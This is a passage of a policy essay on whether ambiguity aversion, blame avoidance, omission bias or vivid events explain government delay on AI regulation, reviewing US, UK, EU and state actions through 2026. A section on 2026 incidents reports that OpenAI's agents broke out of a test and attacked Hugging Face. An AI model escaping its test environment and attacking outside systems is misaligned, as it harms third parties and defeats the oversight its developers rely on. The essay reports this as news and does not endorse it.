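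For a costly measure, though, disagreement about the odds could hold up a decision even if everyone involved were well informed. Suppose a ban on the most powerful models is justified only if the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is at least 5%. In that case, 40% of respondents gave a probability high enough to justify it, and most of the others gave a lower one.

Survey respondents may also differ from the officials who would have to act. Many respondents complained that their colleagues underestimated how fast AI was advancing. "They think they have time to act, react, and plan," one wrote. If the respondents are right, some senior officials may have much lower probabilities in mind, or no estimate at all, and ignorance could still explain why their departments do so little. The survey is evidence against ignorance mainly for officials who already specialise in AI.

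The researchers also did not measure ambiguity aversion. They did not ask how sure respondents were of their probabilities, or offer them a choice between a measure with known odds of success and one with unknown odds. One person might have answered 33% after careful thought, while another, facing far more ambiguity, might have given the same answer because they thought anything from 5% to 80% was possible and picked a number in between.

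## What else makes officials delay or overreact?

Officials who think a danger is serious may still do nothing because they fear blame if their remedy goes wrong. Others may adopt a costly measure because a frightening incident is fresh in people's minds. Neither reaction requires a dislike of unknown probabilities. Psychologists and political scientists have studied both reactions, but rarely in relation to AI.

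### Avoiding blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. For example, if a safety rule works, nobody sees the disaster it prevented, but the companies it restricts know what it cost them. According to Weaver, politicians avoid blame by keeping awkward subjects off the agenda, passing decisions to someone else, finding scapegoats or joining whichever side is winning. They may even give up powers that could have earned them credit.

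The political scientist Christopher Hood described similar tactics for avoiding blame in *The Blame Game* (2011), including delegating responsibility, following a fixed procedure and declining to provide a service at all. Officials might do the same things to escape an ambiguous choice, so an observer cannot tell their motive from their behaviour alone.

Elected officials also judge public managers unevenly. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports Moynihan and Nielsen's finding that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. A regulator who expects this has little to gain from a bold decision that succeeds.

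Blame can also delay policy that most officials want. A Brookings (2013) paper describes American politicians as caught in a "blame trap". They attack their opponents to win votes, and because many bodies can block a law, the result is usually stalemate. Stalemate makes the public more cynical and the next attack more effective.

But fear of blame does not always lead to inaction. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) found that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel stuck to policies labelled as the status quo more than other people did in decision tasks. In *Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias*, Sheffer (2019) ran an experiment with 377 legislators in three countries, varying how accountable they would be for choosing between economic plans. Greater accountability made women more likely to keep the status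 quo and men more likely to abandon it. This gender difference needs replication, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that accountability makes all politicians cautious.

### Defensive decisions

Some of the best figures on how often officials protect themselves come from a survey of 950 managers in a large public administration in Germany (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018, *C. Y. A.*). The survey defined a defensive decision as choosing an option that protects the decision maker over the one that is best for the organisation. Managers reported that, on average, 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty percent reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

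Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the examples of defensive decisions that managers gave, and giving in to pressure from superiors for 19%. Only 3% concerned a lack of information. In one case, a manager avoided a confrontation by keeping a senior colleague who was harming the team, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Managers whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians were no more defensive than the rest. Defensive decisions were more common in teams that responded to failure by looking for someone to blame instead of finding the cause.

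This suggests that officials often have motives for delay unrelated to unknown odds, but it does not show that unknown odds are unimportant. If an official believes that ambiguity makes waiting best for the public, waiting is not defensive under this definition, so the survey would not have counted that official's decision. Defensive decisions may also be more frequent than the survey found, because managers passed the invitation to their subordinates, and managers who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it.

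The survey shows only that blame and defensive decisions are correlated, but an experiment can test whether one causes the other. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when they imagined both a team in which it was unsafe to admit mistakes and a leader who seemed inauthentic. An authentic leader offset the effect of the unsafe team.

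Defensive decisions are not always cautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors who bought assets they thought overvalued before the 2008 financial crisis because everyone else was buying them. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, count officials as defensive if fear of personal loss leads them either to do nothing or to take a different decision. A minister who copies another country's AI ban while privately thinking it excessive would be acting as defensively as one who waits.

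### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Even without an audience, many people judge it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow equal or greater harm by not acting. Psychologists call this omission bias. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarises the best-known test, a hypothetical choice about vaccination from Ritov and Baron (1990). Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate.

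The disease killed 10 in 10,000 children, so someone who only wanted the child to survive would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than that. Most participants set their limit well below 9 in 10,000. Among these participants the average limit was about 5, so a typical one would have refused a vaccine that killed 6. Some would accept no deaths from the vaccine at all. The participants knew all the probabilities, so ambiguity aversion cannot explain their reluctance.

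Another version of the experiment links omission bias to ambiguity. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), some participants learned that certain children were at particular risk of dying from the vaccine, but that no test could show whether their own child was one of them. This made them even more reluctant to vaccinate, although the overall chance of death was unchanged. When certain children were instead at particular risk of dying from the disease, the missing information had no effect. Missing information therefore bothered people when it concerned harm they might cause, but not when it concerned harm they might allow. If officials react the same way, they will give more weight to doubts about an AI rule's side effects than to equally large doubts about the danger it is meant to prevent.

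Omission bias has affected arguments about government too. Baron and Ritov cite a 1972 discussion of whether to seed hurricanes, which means scattering particles in the clouds to weaken the storm. One argument against seeding was that, even if it reduced the total damage, the altered storm would hurt different people and the decision makers would be responsible for that harm.

People may also prefer inaction just because it usually preserves the status quo. But in experiments from 1992 that Baron and Ritov describe, participants favoured inaction even when told that only action would keep the status quo. Schweitzer later found separate biases towards inaction and towards the status quo.

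Critics doubt that omission bias explains much about vaccination. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks were balanced, and a clear majority in both groups chose to do so. They argue that flawed questions in earlier studies made reluctance look more common than it was. Participants chose whichever option they expected to regret less if it turned out badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

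*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), which combines 49 results from 21 samples, reports an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. So omission bias probably exists, but it may affect how people judge an official's decision more than it affects the decision itself. An official who expects others to have this bias has a reason to avoid acting even without sharing it. Similarly, *When taking action means accepting responsibility* reports that parents with stronger omission bias were more reluctant to vaccinate because they expected to feel more culpable for side effects.

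### Vivid dangers

In *Policy Overreaction* (2012), the political scientist Moshe Maor defined overreaction as a policy that imposes real or perceived costs on society without benefits to offset them. If only the real costs and benefits count, a sensible precaution can look like an overreaction in hindsight, which is a reason to judge it by officials' own beliefs and values instead. In later work, Maor argued that governments sometimes respond out of proportion on purpose, for example to reassure a frightened public. Officials' own values may justify such a response if calming the public is one of their aims.

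Fear can also lead people to ignore how unlikely a danger is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "probability neglect" and cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee on what people would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of a $20 fine, people would pay $1 and $18. The probability made much less difference when people imagined pain than when they could only lose money. The odds were known here too, so people can overreact to a vivid danger even without ambiguity.

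A vivid event may also set the scale of the danger officials imagine. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers asked students at Harvard and Wharton how many people foreign terrorists would kill in the following year. The median best estimate was 100 deaths, and the median upper estimate was 3,000, about the number killed in the attacks. A few students (2.4%) imagined more than a million.

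### Paying to remove uncertain dangers

That survey is one of several examples in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019), an article on how the public reacts to dangers with unclear probabilities. The researchers also report three surveys of their own about American drinking water. One covered traces of prescription drugs (4,462 respondents), another covered BPA, a chemical in some plastic bottles (2,797), and the third covered the weedkiller atrazine (812). Respondents said whether they would pay a particular amount each year to remove the danger. The researchers varied the amount and estimated from the answers that households would pay an average of about $157 a year to remove the drugs, $159 for BPA and $147 for atrazine.

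In two of the surveys, respondents also said whether they thought the chemical affected them. The table shows the average yearly payment for each group.

| | Thought it affected them | Not sure | Thought it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | $205 | $174 | $60 |
| Atrazine | $229 | $168 | $83 |

People who were unsure would pay nearly as much as those who thought they were affected. If being unsure means giving each possibility a 50% chance, a person neutral towards ambiguity should pay halfway between the amounts in the outer columns, or about $133 for BPA and $156 for atrazine. The unsure groups would pay more than that, as ambiguity aversion predicts. But they may have thought that the chemicals probably did affect them. If they put the chance at 79% for BPA and 58% for atrazine, that would explain the amounts without any ambiguity aversion.

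Viscusi and colleagues consider the payments far too high. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, a figure American economists often use, paying $157 a year makes sense for a danger that kills about 1 person in 64,000 annually. Across the United States that would be 5,137 deaths a year, roughly as many as workplace accidents cause. The World Health Organization found no compelling reason for extra treatment to remove drugs from water. The calculation probably exaggerates the mistake, because it treats a household's payment as if it protected one person. A typical household has 2.5 people, which lowers the figure to about 2,000 deaths. People may also have wanted to avoid nonfatal illnesses. But even 2,000 deaths is far more than any of the evidence suggests.

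The drug survey ran from May 2008 to October 2009, while the number of national news stories on the subject grew from 109 to 296. The share of people who agreed to pay $50 was the same in the earlier and later months, but the share who agreed to pay $200 fell by six percentage points. Viscusi and colleagues think the coverage made the danger more familiar and less ambiguous. If vividness alone drove people's answers, more of them should have agreed to pay, because more stories should make a danger easier to imagine. However, the financial crisis deepened between the two periods, so people may have had less money to spare.

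These were surveys of households, and officials did not simply follow the public's fears. Canada and the United States banned BPA from baby bottles, which could easily be made from other plastics. Regulators monitored atrazine and took limited, targeted measures, but did nothing about traces of drugs, which would have been very expensive to remove. Viscusi and colleagues call the BPA bans "ambiguity-averse policymaking", but banning something with a cheap substitute may be worthwhile even to an official who doesn't mind ambiguity.

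Stronger evidence of overreaction comes from Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. Across 99 sites, even under the government's pessimistic assumptions about the danger, the median cost of preventing one case of cancer was $10.9 billion, about a thousand times what economists consider it worth. Officials may have had other aims, such as preventing other illnesses, but it is hard to explain so large a gap that way.

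Regulators sometimes act even when they do not know the probabilities. The US Department of Agriculture restricted beef products to protect people from mad cow disease. It did not estimate how much the rules would reduce the danger, because it did not know how the disease harmed humans.

### Precautions can do harm too

The usual defence of such measures is the precautionary principle. Under its strong form, governments should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm even if the evidence is incomplete. Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that precautions can also cause serious harm. Keeping a new medicine off the market may protect patients from side effects but leave others to die of the disease. A ban on any step that might do serious harm would therefore rule out both approving the medicine and refusing it. Sunstein argues that people find the principle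 useful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

Sunstein later accepted a limited role for the maximin rule, which chooses the policy with the best worst case. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein still considers it a bad rule for most regulation, but argues that it can make sense when officials cannot assign probabilities and the worst outcome is catastrophic. The argument is weaker if avoiding the catastrophe is extremely costly or means giving up a chance of enormous benefits, which Sunstein calls "miracles". By this reasoning, a modest restriction on AI is easier to justify than a ban that might block medical research.

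Viscusi and colleagues object that avoiding unknown odds can lower a person's chance of survival. Suppose a person must survive two rounds of a gamble. With known odds, the chance of surviving each round is ½, so the chance of surviving both is ½ × ½ = ¼. With unknown odds, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the same chance applies in both rounds. The average chance of surviving the first round is still ½, but surviving it raises the chance of surviving the second to ⅔, as with two bets on the unknown urn. The chance of surviving both rounds is therefore ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, which is better than with known odds, even though a person who dies in the first round can't learn from it.

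The mathematics is correct, but it depends on the new technology and the alternative having the same average chance of survival in the first round. It shows that ambiguity alone is a poor reason to reject a technology if the aim is to survive as long as possible. It gives officials no reason to accept a new technology that is more dangerous on average than the alternative.

### Biases about advanced AI

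Writers on AI safety have applied many of these ideas to AI, but mostly without testing them. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) review psychological research and suggest how biases might affect AI developers, safety researchers, policymakers and the public. They extend earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky on biases in judging catastrophic dangers. Their review contains no new data on how officials judge AI, and they chose the biases partly by how relevant each one seemed.

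Many of the proposed explanations could account for either delay or overreaction. For example, people judge dangers partly by how easily examples come to mind, so a film about killer robots might make AI seem more dangerous. But nobody can remember a human extinction, so the same habit might make extinction seem less likely than it is. Unless we can predict which effect will be stronger, the theory cannot explain why one government delays and another overreacts.

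Roy-Stang and Davies propose studies such as asking people when they first and last heard about advanced AI and checking whether those occasions predict their present views. They also suggest that advisers list policy options in a different random order for each policymaker, because people remember the first and last items best. A ministry could easily try this.

### Telling the explanations apart

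If ambiguity aversion is the cause, clearer probabilities should change officials' decisions even if nothing else changes. The other explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts that ambiguity aversion does not |
|---|---|
| Blame avoidance | Officials act once inaction becomes harder to defend, even if the probabilities are no clearer. |
| Stalemate | Policy stalls even when most officials want to act, and stalls more where more bodies can block it. |
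| Defensive decisions | Officials privately think another option is better, and choose it more often where failure does not lead to a search for culprits. |
| Omission bias | Officials hesitate to act even when all the odds are known, and let a useful law lapse if keeping it requires a new vote. |
| Vivid events | Officials adopt strong measures after a memorable incident, even if the danger is known to be unlikely, and lose interest as the memory fades. |

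These causes can also combine. Fear of being judged increased ambiguity aversion in laboratory bets, so fear of blame may partly explain why officials dislike unknown odds. In Ritov and Baron's experiment, missing information increased the reluctance to act.

A major accident gives officials new evidence about the odds, frightens the public and makes inaction harder to defend, so it is hard to tell which of these led to a new law afterwards. Smaller events can be more informative. If a newspaper reveals that a minister ignored a warning, the minister has more to fear from doing nothing, but the danger is no better understood. A quick change of policy would then suggest that the minister was avoiding blame. If a technical study narrows the range of probabilities without attracting public attention, a change of policy would suggest that uncertainty about the odds had influenced officials. Even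 then, the change could be a sensible response to new evidence, unless the officials' own figures already justified the policy before the study appeared.

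## Which explanation fits the record on AI?

Few officials have said they were waiting for better evidence and then acted when it came, as they would if unknown odds were the main thing holding up AI policy. In Washington and London, they have mostly defended inaction by pointing to China, the health of the industry or the need for access to American models. Several American states and the European Union have made rules without knowing the odds any better.

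| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority blocks ChatGPT for about four weeks |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a lighter law on the same subject |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act; a British minister all but rules out an AI bill |
| June 2026 | President Trump orders a voluntary review of advanced models; two members of Congress publish a draft federal law |
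| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| August 2026 | The EU gains powers over general-purpose models, having postponed some of its other AI rules |
| September 2026 | Trump rejects international controls on AI |
| December 2026 | Britain's business secretary rejects a national AI law |

### Stalemate and denial in Washington

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, though members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would require audits of four leading developers twice a year but would also freeze states' own laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes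 State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, and that this draft too would override state laws. Better estimates of the odds of catastrophe would not settle the dispute over state laws, because it is about which level of government should make the rules. By the end of the month, the Obernolte–Trahan bill and dozens of others had stalled, and the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee expected no vote until 2027, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), which summarizes a New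 York Times report based on more than 20 interviews. Stalemate explains this well, because many members want a law but opponents of any one part of it can hold up the whole.

Judged by his stated beliefs, President Trump's opposition to AI regulation reflects neither ambiguity aversion nor paralysis. In September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", said the country could not afford to lose the race with China, and warned that regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). Ambiguity aversion affects people who think the odds are unknown, and someone who is sure they are close to zero sees no ambiguity to avoid. Trump's beliefs may be badly wrong, and he has not been entirely consistent about them. A week later he told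 the United Nations that AI was "amazing, but we have to be careful", as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*.

The administration shifted its position once in 2026, after new evidence. In April, Anthropic warned that Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was too dangerous to release. In early June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) treated the order as a major change. The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). So clearer evidence about one danger, cyberattacks, probably helped to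 produce a measure that places little burden on companies, while the odds of a wider catastrophe remained as unclear as before.

Industry pressure may have weakened the order. *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王, 2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days for the review, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the White House compromised on 30. The article appeared in a Chinese military newspaper, so it is a weak source for what happened inside the White House. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also going to the UN to ask for oversight while Trump was denouncing a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). A company can want regulation in general and still lobby against the parts that would burden it most.

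Rivalry with China is a good reason for inaction only if Chinese developers would continue regardless of what the United States did. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though that is far from a promise to slow down. Nobody knows how China would respond to a serious American offer, so a dislike of ambiguity could help explain American inaction. But Trump has spoken as if he knew the answer, saying that President Xi had announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI".

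Lack of public interest may explain some of the earlier delay. McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy played no part in the 2024 presidential election. Lack of interest explains less about 2026, when Trump faced a growing backlash from voters over AI. A shortage of specialists may also matter. *THE COST OF STAYING AHEAD* (City Zero, 2026) cites an April 2026 government audit that found federal agencies had trouble recruiting people who could evaluate contractors' AI proposals. The audit was about buying AI, but a regulator would need people with similar skills.

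### Britain's missing bill

Britain's governing party promised an AI law and has since given several reasons for not passing one. Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Rough recounts. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (debate republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). By December 2026 the government wanted an international agreement first and planned to seek one through its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

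On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave another reason, saying that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law. He also said that no country could pass such a law alone, and that a legal duty to test models before release would be counterproductive. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American companies' systems if a new regulator were created.

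Of all the reasons officials have given, the fear of losing access to American models comes closest to ambiguity aversion. Nobody knows how likely American companies are to withhold their models from Britain. Because this ambiguity is about the remedy, it favours keeping the existing rules, as in the licensing example. But an official who did not mind ambiguity could reach the same conclusion by guessing that the loss is fairly likely and would be very damaging. The Labour MP Liam Byrne rejects Reynolds's argument and says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Ministers could find out more by asking the main companies to state publicly what they would do if a particular bill passed. If the companies credibly promised to stay and ministers still refused to legislate, fear of losing access could hardly explain the refusal.

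Uncertainty about the danger made the government sound more urgent. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. He gave this as a reason for nations to agree on safeguards urgently (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Six days later, Reynolds treated uncertainty about what a law would do as a reason not to pass one.

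Britain has also taken some steps. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI and, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, promised to pass a bill toughening cybersecurity rules for essential services. In October the government proposed a new clause in that bill allowing it to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Ministers seem more willing to legislate against cyberattacks, which they have experienced, than against the unfamiliar risk of losing control of AI. A dislike of unknown odds would explain that preference, but so would the convenience of having a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament.

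Ministers have also taken some powers they have not yet used. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found that they had made none by October. Another minister, Darren Jones, has defended giving Kendall powers before consulting on how to use them. Nation.Cymru's *Westminster ‘must get better at governing for a world with AI’* quotes him saying that she could then legislate "without having to wait eight years". Taking powers early keeps options open, which is sensible under uncertainty if ministers are prepared to use them.

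Disagreement among ministers may matter as much as any of this. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Such disagreement could hold up a bill even if no minister minded ambiguity.

### Europe and three American states

The EU has postponed some of its AI rules but not others. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, and separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The EU delayed some of the high-risk rules after the European Commission proposed this in November 2025, saying the technical standards companies needed were not ready. But the rules for general-purpose models went ahead. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to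 evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

Practical readiness explains the EU's delay of its rules for high-risk uses better than a dislike of unknown odds does. The Commission had published a code of practice for general-purpose models by July 2025 but still lacked the standards for high-risk uses. If a dislike of unknown odds had caused the delay, the EU would more likely have delayed the rules for general-purpose models instead, because loss of control over such a model has almost no track record, while unfair hiring is a familiar problem with a long history of court cases.

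A lack of staff may limit what the Commission can do with its new powers. By Parekh's account, the Commission has about 40 people in its AI safety unit and appointed its scientific panel on advanced models only in June 2026. In September, commissioners were also undecided about whether tougher rules would do economic and geopolitical harm if no other country followed.

Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI while Congress argued. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state had required, according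 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These states knew no more than Congress about the odds of disaster, but they chose fairly cheap measures. A company with over $500 million in annual revenue can publish a safety plan at little cost, so an official can support requiring one even if the chance of disaster is very low. Governor Kathy Hochul made New York's law cheaper still by negotiating the maximum fine for a first violation down from $10 million to $1 million. She also said that the federal government was lagging behind, which is a reason to act regardless of the odds.

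Party politics also fits the record. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states, so Republicans could not block a bill. Ambiguity aversion cannot easily explain why these states acted and Congress did not, unless state politicians mind unknown odds less than members of Congress do, or respond to them differently.

### A veto and three bans

California had rejected a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year before it adopted SB 53. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety plans and make sure they could shut a model down, and they could have been sued if it caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them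 for anything dangerous, and that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom cited missing evidence more clearly than any other official discussed here, and he then asked a group of academics to supply some. They reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 three months later. Despite the timing, the lighter burden of SB 53 probably mattered more than any new evidence. The academics mainly recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They did not estimate the odds of a catastrophe, which were about as uncertain in 2025 as in 2024. SB 53 was much lighter than the bill he vetoed in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed it.

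Italy's ban on ChatGPT had little to do with unknown odds, though it is sometimes cited as an overreaction to AI. In March 2023 the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal information and the absence of age checks. The authority did not need to forecast anything, because these were alleged breaches of existing law. OpenAI made changes and restored the service about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

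Proposals to ban superintelligence respond much more directly to uncertainty about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban by early September 2026, according to Axios. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel presented another, and more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused but was exploring narrower measures against national security threats (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Neither ban has become law.

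The maxmin rule can favour a ban like this, but so can ordinary expected value. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger that the chance of human extinction within a decade is over 10% could want superintelligence stopped without being averse to ambiguity. A proposal that has not become law does none of the harm that would make it an overreaction. None of the governments discussed here has banned the development of advanced AI, so there is no ban to examine for overreaction on that scale.

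### Did the incidents of 2026 change anything?

Governments' responses to the AI incidents of July and August 2026 are the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because all of them received the same news at about the same time. Until then, officials could only guess whether AI agents would break out of a test and attack an outside company. OpenAI's agents then did so, breaking into Hugging Face. If missing evidence had been the main obstacle to new laws, they should have become easier to pass after that.

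- In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems but could not attract enough interest, according to Parekh. Trump made his "hoax" remarks in September, after the incidents.
- California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported.
- The British government announced that it would set up a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Rough notes that Computer Weekly likened this to creating first responders for cyberattacks. The government still did not introduce an AI bill.
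- In the EU, the break-in fell into a legal grey zone because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release. By early December the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters.

Officials mostly used powers and institutions they already had, and their positions on new laws hardly changed. This counts against the idea that governments had only been waiting for evidence. The evidence also cannot explain why California went to court while the White House dismissed the danger, since both had the same evidence. Party and existing legal powers explain that difference better.

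The test is weak, though, because the incidents left most of the ambiguity in place. Suppose a minister thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is either 1% or 10% and finds both equally plausible. Suppose also that an incident like this had an 80% chance of happening if the true figure is 10%, and a 40% chance if it is 1%. After the incident, the higher figure is twice as plausible as the lower one, and the minister's average estimate rises from 5.5% to 7%. But the range is still 1% to 10%, so a minister who follows the maxmin rule, and therefore considers only the worst case in that range, would make the same choice as before. An unchanged policy is therefore compatible with ambiguity aversion.

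Five months is also a short time to pass a law. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, and Americans were preparing for congressional elections in November. *The Pacing Problem Is Structural* (Diallo, 2026) argues that governments lag behind AI because their institutions are slow by design, not because officials lack the will to act. That explains slowness in general, but not why a government would reject a law outright. Where governments did act, they may have been responding to voters alarmed by the incidents rather than to better evidence.

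A record like this one cannot prove whether ambiguity aversion delayed a law. It consists largely of reasons that officials gave in public, and officials choose those reasons partly because they are easy to defend. A minister can say that Britain might lose access to the best models, but is unlikely to admit to being afraid of a choice with unknown odds. Nobody can observe what officials would have done had they known the odds. News reports also cover failed bills and controversial speeches, but rarely the uncertain proposals that civil servants drop before a minister sees them, and ambiguity avoidance may be most common at that stage.

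### How much evidence should officials demand?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands like Newsom's for evidence can cause harmful delay. They point out that calls for more evidence helped postpone regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They also argue that the evidence on AI is lopsided, because harms that have already happened are easier to study than unprecedented ones and AI companies control much of what outsiders can examine. A government that insists on strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect dangers that are new or that companies keep quiet about.

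They propose making evidence-gathering the first aim of regulation. They list 15 policies to that end, including registers of AI models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. All seven jurisdictions they examined, among them the United States, Britain, China and the EU, could have adopted more of these policies. The comparison with tobacco is less convincing as a general argument, because it starts from a product that turned out to be deadly. Companies have presumably also asked for evidence about dangers that turned out to be small.

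The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a probability. Insurers use records of similar events, but there is no record of comparable extinctions. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whose judgement is good when the event is so rare. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 0.01% will look about equally accurate unless the event happens. In a forecasting tournament they discuss, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

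They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number based on somebody's intuition does not provide one. Gilboa and colleagues said much the same about starting a war based on a chosen probability. This is a good objection to a ban that rests on a single estimate, but a weaker one to taking catastrophe seriously at all, because leaving AI alone also implies a view of the odds.

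In practice, the two sides agree on a good deal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that reduce uncertainty, such as monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, and for making society more resilient when things go wrong. Laws like SB 53 should appeal to both sides, because the incident reports they require produce evidence at low cost. The sides differ more over expensive restrictions aimed at dangers that have not yet appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting who can have powerful models, partly because that would concentrate power in a few companies. If Casper and colleagues are right, waiting for proof before restricting anything could mean waiting too long.

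Reynolds's argument is a problem for both sides. If compulsory testing would drive companies out of a country, a law meant to produce evidence could leave officials with less of it. The threat seems more serious for Britain than for the United States or the EU, which are much larger markets.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulators cannot use risk management to prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and prefers insurance and compensation after the event. That might work for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but it would not work for a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Insurers also need some idea of the odds before they can set a price.

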